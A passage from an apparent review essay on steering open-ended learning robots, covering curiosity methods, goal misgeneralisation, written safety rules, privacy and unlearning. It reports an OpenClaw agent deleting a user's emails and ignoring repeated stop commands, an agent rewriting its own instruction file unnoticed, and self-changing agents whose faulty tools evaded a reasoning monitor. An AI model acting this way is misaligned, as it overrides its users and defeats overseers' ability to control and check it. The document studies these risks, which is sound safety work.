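| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI focuses practice very well, but its agent also learned about 68 boring tasks, compared with about 46 for the agent that followed learning progress alone. If all the learnable tasks offered equal progress, the 90 boring ones together would have received only about 0.6% of OMNI's practice. Mislabelling probably doesn't explain this, since an agent with perfect labels performed almost identically. More likely, an agent that gets good at collecting wood can collect three pieces without practising that task separately.

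For household robots, the most important result in this line of research may be that keeping a robot from practising a skill doesn't keep it from learning that skill if it practises a similar one. A robot that has learned to open the toy cupboard may well be able to open the medicine cabinet the first time it tries. Private information is different, because practising on cupboards won't teach the robot what is in a letter.

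Zhang, Lehman and colleagues also used GPT-4 to invent the tasks in a simulated kitchen. In one example, the prompt stated that the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, and the tasks GPT-4 generated included picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine. These are sensible skills for a kitchen, though the parents of a toddler might not want a robot to learn the two that involve a knife.

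A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check, using a model to compare each new task with the most similar archived tasks and determine whether the new one is still interesting.

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, applied the idea to camera images. They let an agent explore out of curiosity, showed GPT-4 pairs of the resulting images, and asked which was more interesting. A smaller network learned to score images from the answers, and the agent's world model learned to predict the scores. The agent then explored for

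$$r = \hat r_{\text{interest}} + \beta\, r_{\text{disagreement}}$$

with a small $\beta$ in dull situations and a larger one once the predicted interest passed a threshold. The agent therefore heads for something interesting first and tries out new actions when it gets there.

An agent that followed disagreement alone mostly stretched its arm when placed at a simulated desk with a drawer, buttons, blocks and a sliding cabinet. The SENSEI agent handled most of the objects more often than that agent did. A test in a dungeon game showed that SENSEI also needed the disagreement term. Without it, the agent fetched a key, carried it to a chest and stayed there without opening it, because standing beside a chest with a key already counted as interesting.

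Opening the desk drawer produced one of the peaks in the interest score. This is useful if the robot is meant to learn about drawers, but worrying if the drawer contains private letters. People find other people's letters interesting, so a model that has learned human interests may well direct the robot to them. A robot that only stretches its arm aimlessly in the air would learn little, but it would not learn anything private. The method also begins with a long period of unguided exploration to collect images for GPT-4 to compare, so some unintended learning could happen before the steering starts.

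The judgements have technical weaknesses too. Sancaktar and colleagues found that they got worse when one object hid another, and used a second camera to compensate. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) says that scores from models of this type are useful for coarse judgements but can be inconsistent from one moment to the next, which makes them less reliable as a step-by-step reward. Training a separate network on comparisons, as SENSEI does, may reduce this inconsistency.

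### Do models choose as people do?

These methods assume that language models have absorbed human ideas about what is worth learning. Molinaro, August and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (March 2026). They compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player chose one of six potions and tried to guess its sequence of two or four ingredients. After 144 rounds, the player took a surprise test on all six potions, so a player who had kept brewing the same one did badly.

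People succeeded in 40% of the free rounds and 64% of the test rounds for those six potions. They typically learned one recipe after another and then went back over them. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people in the free rounds but worse in the test, because they tended to repeat a potion they had already solved. They and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also preferred easy potions more strongly than people did. Most of the models, unlike people, favoured whichever potion came first in the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly on those potions in the test and repeated itself about as often as people did, but it spread its choices less evenly.

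Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a human participant would, made little difference to the overall pattern. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may behave differently and that their game is far simpler than real life. They also point out that matching human choices isn't always desirable.

The finding applies most directly to robots that get their practice goals from a language model, because a model that tends to pick easy, familiar goals could keep a robot practicing what it can already do. The finding applies less to OMNI in Crafter, where the model judged a list of tasks and a separate measure of learning progress discouraged needless repetition. Even a model that chose exactly as people do would only reproduce what people choose to learn for themselves, which may differ from what an owner wants a robot to learn in their home.

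### The case for useless discoveries

In 2015, the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman made a general argument against steering too closely towards a goal. The steps that lead to an ambitious result often look nothing like it, so a search that rewards only resemblance to the goal will miss them. A search does better if it collects whatever is new and interesting, because some of these discoveries will later turn out to be steps towards the result. This argument challenges a bias towards goals that resemble earlier successes. For example, a robot that will one day pack soft fruit might learn more from squeezing a sponge than from another hour of handling apples.

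In Crafter, for example, some harder tasks require the agent to complete easier ones several times first, so the agent may later need the ability to collect several pieces of wood, even though OMNI treats it as boring. Stanley and Lehman both helped write *OMNI*, so they evidently don't think every discovery deserves equal time.

Several experiments have found that free discovery helps with later tasks. Cartoni and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Seepanomwan, Santucci and Baldassarre, in which outcomes a humanoid robot discovered through intrinsic motivation helped it achieve a user's goals. In Zhang and colleagues' more recent work on playful robots, skills from randomly chosen play raised a simple coding agent's success at later tasks only from 23.2% to 24.7%, while skills from play that favoured novel tasks of moderate difficulty raised it to 32.3%. Play was therefore useful mainly when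 it was selective, even though the selection was not based on what people wanted.

In the same study, skills practised earlier do seem to have helped with a later task. With skills that a simulated one-armed robot had practised, success at lifting an object with two arms rose from 5 to 17 trials out of 50. On a physical robot, success rose from 24 to 31 trials out of 80, which could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a skill that doesn't fit the task can hurt performance.

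In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding assistants a simulated body on an island with blocks, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents spent 30 hours there with no task, and kept notes. The researchers then gave each agent four tasks and compared them with agents that had never seen the island. When asked to get as many objects as possible onto the highest peak, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the newcomers 3.5. Six agents had discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the designers didn't know was possible. After the researchers deleted this trick from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the peak.

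Free discovery also had drawbacks. One agent spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures and never learned to climb. Another wrote down the false claim that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. Unintended knowledge can therefore be useless or harmful simply because it is wrong.

Experiments by Cloos and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues show that free play can be better than no play, but neither compared free play with the same amount of practice directed by a purpose. Cartoni and colleagues did compare directed with undirected exploration, and directed exploration did better on the tasks within the purpose. However, reaching for a cube and putting it in a box needs few stepping stones, so their experiment was not a hard test of Stanley and Lehman's argument.

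### How much steering is enough

The right amount of steering depends on how likely the owner is to ask for something outside the stated purpose, how long the robot can explore, and how much harm it could do on the way. A simple model shows how these interact. Suppose a share $q$ of later requests falls within the purpose, and the robot's failure rate on either kind of request starts at 100% and halves with each hour of practice on that kind. With $a$ hours of steered practice and $b$ hours of free exploration, the expected failure rate is

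$$q\,2^{-a} + (1-q)\,2^{-b}$$

If the total time is fixed and long enough for both, this is lowest when

$$a - b = \log_2\frac{q}{1-q}$$

When nine requests in ten fall within the purpose, a robot should spend about 3.2 hours more on the purpose than on free exploration. If it has only two hours, it should spend both on the purpose. With ten hours, it should spend about 6.6 on the purpose and 3.4 on free exploration, and with the 20.8 hours of the REAL competition, about 12 and 8.8. The more time a robot has, the weaker the case for steering as a way to save time.

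The risk of harm changes how long a robot should explore freely. Suppose the owner will make 100 requests, and free exploration can help with ten of them. The first free hour prevents five failures, and each later hour prevents half as many as the one before, so the fourth prevents about 0.6 and the fifth about 0.3. Suppose also that each free hour carries a 1% chance that the robot goes through somebody's bag, which the owner considers as bad as 50 failed requests. The expected harm from each free hour is then equivalent to half a failed request, so the robot should stop exploring freely after four hours, however much time it has left.

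The model rests on the assumption that neither kind of practice helps the other. The robot should explore freely more if doing so teaches it skills that help it learn others, and less if practice within the purpose teaches neighbouring skills anyway, as it seems to have done in Crafter. Designers could find out by training the same robot with several strengths of steering and measuring how well it does what the owner asked for, how well it handles requests nobody predicted, and what it has learned that the owner didn't want. Cartoni and colleagues tried only equal weights and measured mainly the first of these, so the best setting for their robot is still unknown.

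## Carrying a purpose into new places and over time

Cartoni and colleagues trained and tested their arm at the same simulated table. A robot that people buy will work in rooms its designers never saw and keep learning there for months or years. What it pursues can change in that time, even if nobody changes the wording of its purpose.

### Damaged fruit in an unfamiliar shop

Suppose a greengrocer gets a robot that learned the purpose "remove damaged fruit" in another shop. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, which uses a similar example, suggests how the robot could ground the purpose in the new shop. The robot first divides what it sees into objects and recognises them. It then identifies the ones relevant to the purpose and generates candidate goals, such as a bench without bruised pears. In practice, it also has to test these goals by pursuing them and checking whether the results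 satisfy the purpose.

A mistake at any step teaches the robot something wrong, and what it learns depends on the step.

| Step | Mistake in the new shop | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | It takes ripe, wrinkled passion fruit for rotten plums | A false fact about the shop's plums |
| Decide which objects matter | It treats the apples in a customer's bag as stock | How to take things out of bags |
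| Generate goals | It accepts any state with no damaged fruit on the bench | How to push pears off the back of the bench |
| Test goals | Its camera can't see the underside of a pear | How to hide a bruise by turning the pear over |

A manager who only glances at the bench would notice the missing passion fruit, but would probably approve the other three results. The robot would then keep practising the wrong skill and get better at it. If each step independently goes right 95% of the time, all four go right only about 81% of the time.

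### A correct objective and the wrong goal

The robot may also have learned the wrong rule in the first shop. Suppose the staff there always moved damaged fruit to the left end of the bench. "Take the damaged fruit" and "take the fruit on the left" would then have picked out the same fruit in every training case, so even perfect feedback couldn't have shown the robot which one people meant. If it learned the second rule, it would skilfully remove whatever was on the left in the new shop.

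Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation when a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the goal it learned merely fitted the training cases. An incomplete proxy is a different problem because the objective itself is wrong.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, although nothing in training had indicated that colour mattered more than shape.

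Counting successes can hide the problem. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's successes therefore probably came from running into the coin on the way rather than from a partly learned goal.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. A designer could similarly scatter a few damaged pears along the bench, but would first have to suspect that position was the problem, and a real shop contains many other coincidences. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will carry into new settings. With good predictions, designers would know which coincidences to break up.

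An open-ended learning robot can run into the same problem without moving to a new place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned continuously in a small simulated world and earned rewards for chopping trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most copies of its world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the loss was permanent. The agent's growing skill had created a situation that its earlier experience didn't cover, and open-ended learning is meant to create such situations.

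### Robot arms that return to the old place

The best recent evidence on robots comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can fail in new scenes even when they have the right goal. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 50 simulated tasks in *From Intention to Execution* and found that they often had sensible intentions in unfamiliar situations but struggled to carry them out.

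Zhang, Li and colleagues reported something closer to the CoinRun result in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026). They tested six models on simulated tasks, swapping the requested object with another but keeping the instruction the same. Five models closed the gripper almost only where the requested object had been in training, although something else was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

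The researchers then looked inside π0.5. When an object moved, the model's attention to the object's name followed it to the new position, so the model had evidently located it. Information from the instruction could affect the arm's movements either directly or through the image, and the researchers blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64, because the direct route had been pulling the arm back to the object's old position.

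With every object in its usual place, π0.5 succeeded in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route, so a test in the training environment would not have revealed the conflict. Without any further training of the model, the researchers also strengthened the route through the image and weakened the direct one. This raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a standard benchmark with moved objects.

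Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system can do the intended task in the new situation. π0.5 fits this definition fairly well, because it did much better without learning anything new. The related model π0 fits less well. Neither block led it to the moved object, so it may have lost the ability to find the object. All six models learned from people's demonstrations and did not choose their own goals. A robot that practised for weeks at a bench where nothing moved could plausibly learn the same habit, but this experiment didn't test that.

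More training of the same kind may not keep a robot from learning the wrong things. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe policies that respond to a familiar noun with the action that went with it in training, even when the verb has changed. They warn that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing these shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) similarly concludes that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation.

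### Missions the robot gives itself

A robot can also gain new purposes after its owner has started using it. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* allows a robot to create instrumental missions, which support a need or mission it already has. The greengrocer's robot might adopt the mission "keep empty crates nearby" because it needs somewhere to put damaged fruit. Much of the value of autonomy comes from this ability, since owners don't want to list every preparatory step.

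Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to pursue a means as an end. Their agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and fetching them delayed its rewards. Similarly, a robot that had learned to value crates where they were scarce might fill a storeroom with them.

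In the framework, this risk comes from instrumental missions. A mission from a person inherits that person's utilities, but the robot itself generates the utility function for an instrumental mission, so the earlier proof of alignment doesn't cover it. A designer could reduce the risk by having the robot keep recalculating how much an instrumental mission contributes to its parent mission. Once there are enough crates for the day's fruit, another crate contributes nothing, and the robot should stop collecting them.

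The owner's wishes may change too. If the greengrocer starts selling juice, bruised apples become usable and the robot should throw out only rotten ones. The owner can revise the mission in a sentence, as the user did in the framework's scenario of visits by day and night. But the robot may still have a well-practised habit of throwing out anything with a brown patch. The results for π0.5 give reason to expect that a robot can keep following old habits despite new information.

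### Instructions that disappear

In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents. Their evidence that instructions can fail in use includes two incidents with OpenClaw, a software agent that runs on its owner's computer.

In the better-documented incident, an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, after losing her instruction to ask first. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), the routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its working memory to make room, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

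Yue's posts support Sheth and colleagues' summary, but they also suggest that compaction, though a likely cause, may not be the only one. A screenshot shows her sending "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent kept issuing commands. Losing an old instruction doesn't by itself explain why the agent ignored new ones. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, might have missed something, and hadn't figured that part out.

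The other incident is much harder to verify. An agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that shapes its behaviour, and nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues cite a post by CrewClaw, a vendor, and no first-hand account seems to be public. The mechanism is real, however. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that an agent can edit these files and that OpenClaw inserts them into its prompt. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user describes finding a "Strategic decision filter" that the agent had worked out by watching the user and written into its notes. The user thought the filter was accurate but had never told it to the agent.

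Neither agent was exploring for novelty's sake, so the incidents are better evidence about long-running memory than about open-ended learning. Sheth and colleagues present them as precursors. As a simple precaution, a robot designer can still store the purpose where neither compaction nor the robot's own edits can change it, and reload it regularly. This protects the wording but not the robot's interpretation of it.

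### Why one inspection is not enough

Sheth and colleagues define an open-ended system as one whose outputs remain novel and learnable to an observer. Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, there would always be later outputs harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the system's history improves the observer's predictions. For a robot, an output could be a new skill.

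They then define the estimated risk of a future output as

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$$

where $A_{t'}$ is the output at a later time $t'$, $h$ is the harm it does, and $M_t$ is the observer's predictive model at time $t$. An output is acceptably safe if this risk is no greater than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^* : \quad R_t(A_{t'}) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

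The system first produces an output with an acceptable risk and later one with an unacceptable risk. An inspector who approved the system because of the first output would also have approved the second. Sheth and colleagues give a matching condition for alignment, and acknowledge that it can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone.

The same is true of the risk condition. The definition of novelty doesn't mention $h$, so it can't imply that harm increases. For example, a robot that builds ever stranger structures out of soft blocks in a padded room could remain novel forever without doing any harm.

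Nor does novelty give an inspector a reason to expect rising estimates. For an ideal inspector who forgets nothing and updates by Bayes' rule,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t'}(A_{t^*}) \mid M_t] = R_t(A_{t^*})$$

so today's estimate already equals the average of the estimates the inspector might hold later. New evidence can push the estimate up or down, but if the inspector expected it to go up, today's estimate should already be higher.

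Novelty does weaken the inspection. Suppose an inspector tests 100 of a robot's skills, picked at random, and finds none harmful. If later skills come from the same distribution, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of them are harmful. But the tests support no such limit if the later skills are unlike anything the robot has done before. Sheth and colleagues are right that a single certificate can't cover an open-ended system, even one that is becoming safer.

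The total risk can also grow even if each new skill is no riskier than the last. If every skill carries the same small, independent risk, serious harm becomes almost certain as the robot keeps learning new skills. But if the first hundred skills carry a combined risk of 5%, and each further hundred carries half the risk of the hundred before, the total never reaches 10%. Researchers would need experiments to find out which case is closer to a real robot.

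### Does experience make agents less safe?

Most of the available experiments test agents built on language models. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let such agents save lessons from harmless tasks, including simulated household tasks, and then gave them harmful instructions. The agents became more likely to comply with all seven models tested. An agent based on GPT-4o carried out 21.2% of the harmful household instructions before it gathered experience and 27.9% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the saved lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 23.4%, so the content of the lessons seems to have mattered more than their length.

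The saved lessons described how to get things done but rarely when to refuse. Adding experiences of refusal limited the damage, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. The harmful requests in these tests came from people, so the results don't show what an agent would choose to learn by itself.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with fixed versions of the same assistants. The self-changing assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the fixed versions failed none. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that only the self-changing assistants would fail. Across all the candidate tests from that search, the self-changing assistants failed 32% and the fixed versions failed 24%. This comparison is fairer, although the tests still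 came from a search for failures.

One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, though it should have hidden them by default. A tool like that can work well for its original task but leak information in a later one. For one of the models, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor did worst when the agents had changed their tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool is faulty.

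These studies are good evidence that learning from ordinary tasks can make an agent less safe, but weaker evidence that the risk keeps rising. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, compliance with harmful instructions rose early and then levelled off, although they report that safety declined further in longer runs. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that changes driven by memory could happen abruptly after particular incidents.

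*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) claims that a loss of 1% per generation adds up to 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is correct, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, but it assumes that every generation loses the same share and that nobody repairs the damage.

Even so, the calculation is a reason to compare each new version of a learning robot with the original. An inspector who compares each version only with the one before might dismiss a 1% decline every time, even though the fifth version is already about 5% worse than the original. The greengrocer's robot should therefore repeat the tests it passed when new, with the damaged fruit in different places each time. Because some changes are abrupt, it should also repeat them after a move, a revised mission or a change to its stored instructions, without waiting for the next scheduled inspection.

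## Forbidding actions and forbidding knowledge

Inspections find a problem only after the robot has learned something, so most owners would rather forbid the learning in advance. Suppose an owner tells a kitchen robot never to touch the letters on the counter. The robot wipes around them for a month, but its camera takes thousands of pictures of the counter, and in some of them the top letter lies open. Although the robot has obeyed the rule, it now has a legible copy of the letter.

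The owner forbade an action but also wanted to forbid some knowledge. In other cases, only the action is a problem. A robot shouldn't smash a vase, but nobody minds it knowing that vases break. Designers need separate tools for the two, because rules about actions cover what happens in the room, but restricting knowledge requires rules about the robot's sensors, its memory and the models it trains.

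### Limits and penalties

In the purpose framework, a prohibition is an avoidance purpose, which gives a negative utility to outcomes the person wants to avoid. A designer can also build a prohibition into the robot as an "avoidance need", which Baldassarre and colleagues consider relevant for ethical purposes. They suggest giving safety needs a higher priority when children or animals are around. They also note that a utility is usually assigned to a state, while a reward can be assigned to a change and the action that caused it. A handbag can look the same before and after a robot searches it, so the penalty has to apply to the act of opening it.

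A penalty is still only a price, and a large enough gain can outweigh it unless the prohibition has strict priority. Constrained learning uses a limit instead:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \leq d$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which could be a curiosity reward, and $c_t$ is a cost, such as 1 for every broken object. The policy $\pi$ must keep the expected total cost at or below the limit $d$. A common method is to maximise $r_t - \lambda c_t$ and adjust the weight $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the total cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the total cost is well below the limit.

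Suppose a robot can tidy gently, putting away four toys a day and breaking nothing, or tidy fast, putting away ten and breaking something every other day. If each toy earns one point and each breakage loses 11, fast tidying earns $10 - 0.5 \times 11 = 4.5$ points a day, more than the 4 from gentle tidying, so the robot always tidies fast. If each breakage loses 13, fast tidying earns only 3.5, so the robot always tidies gently. If the designer instead limits breakages to an average of 0.1 a day, the best policy is to tidy fast on one day in five, chosen at random, which puts away an average of 5.2 toys a day.

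With a limit on breakage, the designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but the robot uses up its whole allowance, about 36 broken objects a year. For a guest's handbag, the only sensible limit is zero. The limit also applies only to the policy the robot ends up with, not to its behavior while learning. Unless someone tells the robot in advance which actions cause damage, it has to learn this by breaking things.

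Both methods need a list of costs. Side-effect penalties are an attempt to cover harms that nobody listed:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\, D(s_t, s_t^{\varnothing})$$

The state $s_t^{\varnothing}$ is how the room would look if the robot had done nothing, and $D$ measures how much that differs from how the room looks now. Smashing a vase increases $D$ even if nobody mentioned vases. But putting a toy in the toy box also increases $D$, so $\lambda$ has to be small enough to let the robot work.

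This is harder with an exploring robot, because it learns by changing things. ALAN, the exploring arm that Mendonca and colleagues built, earned part of its reward for visible change. If a penalty with weight $\lambda$ measured change in the same way, that part of the reward would become $(1-\lambda)$ times the change. The robot would still seek change if $\lambda$ were below 1, and would avoid all change if $\lambda$ were above 1. It makes more sense to penalise only changes the robot can't undo. A robot could then roll a ball around without penalty, but would be penalised for dropping and breaking a glass.

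None of this keeps the letter on the counter private, because taking a picture of it changes nothing in the room and $D$ stays at zero. Some penalties instead measure how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve various other goals. If one of those goals were "repeat what is written in the letters", taking the picture would count as a side effect, but a designer would have to think of including that goal.

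### Written rules and how well models keep them

Most owners would find it easier to write "don't leave the stove on" than to choose a value for $\lambda$. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied sets of such rules, which they called constitutions. A model that handles images and text receives the constitution, a picture, a description of the situation and an instruction, and decides whether following the instruction would break a rule. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flagged a fire hazard and proposed turning the stove off first.

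Staging thousands of accidents would be unsafe, so the researchers generated dangerous scenarios instead. Given an ordinary photograph from a home or office, a model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table. An image generator made the change, and the model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. Other scenarios came from hospital injury reports. The resulting test, the ASIMOV benchmark, measures how often a model's judgments about which instructions are undesirable match people's. The best match rate with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

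Models are better at recognising danger than at acting on it. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on a second version of the benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average, but the top score for judging how an action would affect the risk was 74%. In another test, models were given a rule about the robot's body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could handle. They pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More reasoning time generally helped, especially for small models, and extra training on only 200 examples gave a robotics model the lowest violation rate.

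Models have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to another model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes two safety tests, one of whether a model keeps to physical constraints and one of whether it notices people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, gives the scores from Google DeepMind's chart.

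| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

A score of 97.9% is excellent for a planner but low for enforcing a prohibition. If a household gave the robot 100 separate decisions as hard as those in the test, the chance of at least one violation would be about 88%. Google doesn't present the model as a safeguard either. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), bars using the model in safety-critical work, and its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping when a person comes close as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

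Newer tests come closer to measuring what a robot does. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic measures whether a planner refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), the AI agent controls a simulated robot, and the result depends on what physically happens. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews such tests and finds no benchmark that measures whether real robots do what real users intend over repeated sessions. An open-ended learning robot would need one because it changes between sessions.

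Checking written rules also requires a description of what the robot is about to do. A robot that gets its practice tasks from a language model already has one, because the tasks are in words. A robot that explores with random arm movements has only motor commands to check, and "Turn the elbow by 12 degrees" breaks no rule, even if there is a vase beside the elbow. The robot could instead check its world model's prediction of the result against the rules, but those predictions are least accurate for actions it hasn't tried.

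### Why the list of prohibitions stays incomplete

Sermanet and colleagues give examples of everyday safety rules: don't put a soft toy on a hot stove, don't serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, keep a wine glass upright. They call such rules "hard to exhaustively enumerate", and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on an earlier Google DeepMind model, calls them "innumerable".

A list of prohibitions therefore has the same gap as a list of goals, because the robot treats whatever nobody mentioned as unimportant. Forgetting a prohibition can do more harm, though. A forgotten goal leaves the robot without a skill that the owner can ask for later, but the owner may not notice a forgotten prohibition until the robot has broken an heirloom.

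Broad rules such as "respect people's privacy" cover more cases, but the model has to work out what they mean in each one. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, prescriptive constitution worked better than a short one when the underlying model was adversarial or compromised. But specific rules have trouble with context. A rule against picking up chainsaws, for example, makes sense for a robot clearing the dinner table but not for a demolition robot. The researchers also had a model amend constitutions automatically, which raised agreement for one from 68.7% to 80.6% and tended to make the rules more general.

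A designer can instead list what is allowed. "Open only the toy box and the fruit crate" protects handbags, drawers and medicine cabinets without naming them, and if the designer leaves something off the list, the robot fails to learn a skill. This is probably the best available rule for containers in a home. But it removes much of the appeal of open-ended learning, because the robot can't discover that the cupboard under the sink holds the cloths it needs. It also limits only what the robot opens, so the robot can still see the letter on the counter.

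### From the camera to the memory

The robot can learn from the letter only if the camera captures it, the robot keeps the image, and, in many designs, a model then trains on it. A designer can intervene at each of these stages, and intervening earlier offers more protection.

The surest method is to keep the robot from sensing the information at all. A robot without a microphone can't record a conversation. Low-resolution images also help. The simulated arm that Cartoni and colleagues steered towards blue cubes learned from images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which a letter on a kitchen counter would be unreadable. Limiting where a robot can go is less effective than it seems, because a robot that stays out of the bedroom can still see in through the door.

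*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a study that combined several such measures in a prototype robot that reminded families about daily routines at home. The researchers explained when the robot would take a picture, agreed with each family where it could go, limited the number of photographs, did as much processing as they could locally, and gave the families privacy switches. Some participants still found the system intrusive. The researchers suggest letting families inspect what the robot has captured, which would also help owners notice when it has learned something it wasn't meant to.

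Consent is hard to settle permanently. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that visitors come and go, staff rotate and a resident's understanding may change. Some residents feel safer when a robot monitors them, while others refuse sensing even when it could help them. The paper recommends cautious default settings and easy ways to pause the sensors. But continuous learning will create pressure to collect more data. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) notes that the perception a companion robot uses to adapt to a household also increases the amount and sensitivity of the data it gathers.

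If the camera has to stay on, the robot can filter its images before storing them. The privacy association IAPP recommends collecting identifying details about people only when there is a specific need. According to Utomo, Google requires developers who use its robotics models to notify people near the robot and get their consent, and it also asks for face blurring. But blurring faces leaves letters readable, and a filter can only remove private things it recognises. It can also fail on any frame. If it missed 2% of frames independently, a letter in view for 100 frames would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once. But real errors tend to cluster, so a filter may catch one letter in every frame and miss another in all of them.

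The robot could also use an image to steer around the letter and then leave that image out of training. One reason to do so is that a model trained on household data may memorise personal information and later reveal it, according to *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study based on 19 interviews about social robots in the home.

Leaving private images out of training can keep a curious robot interested in what they show. Suppose a robot earns a reward wherever its predictors disagree, and the designer excludes every picture of the inside of a handbag. The predictors never learn what is in there, so they will probably go on disagreeing, and the robot will keep earning a reward for looking. Rewarding prediction error causes the same problem. Rewarding learning progress doesn't, because a model that never trains on the inside of the bag never gets better at predicting it. With the other two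 signals, the designer has to remove the curiosity reward as well as the images, for example by setting the reward to zero whenever a detector finds something private, and I know of no way to avoid needing the detector.

### Removing what the robot has already learned

Deleting a picture from the memory buffer is easy if somebody can find it. Removing its influence from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning, is much harder. Research on unlearning in robots is recent and sparse, and it deals mainly with behaviour and hardly at all with private facts about a household.

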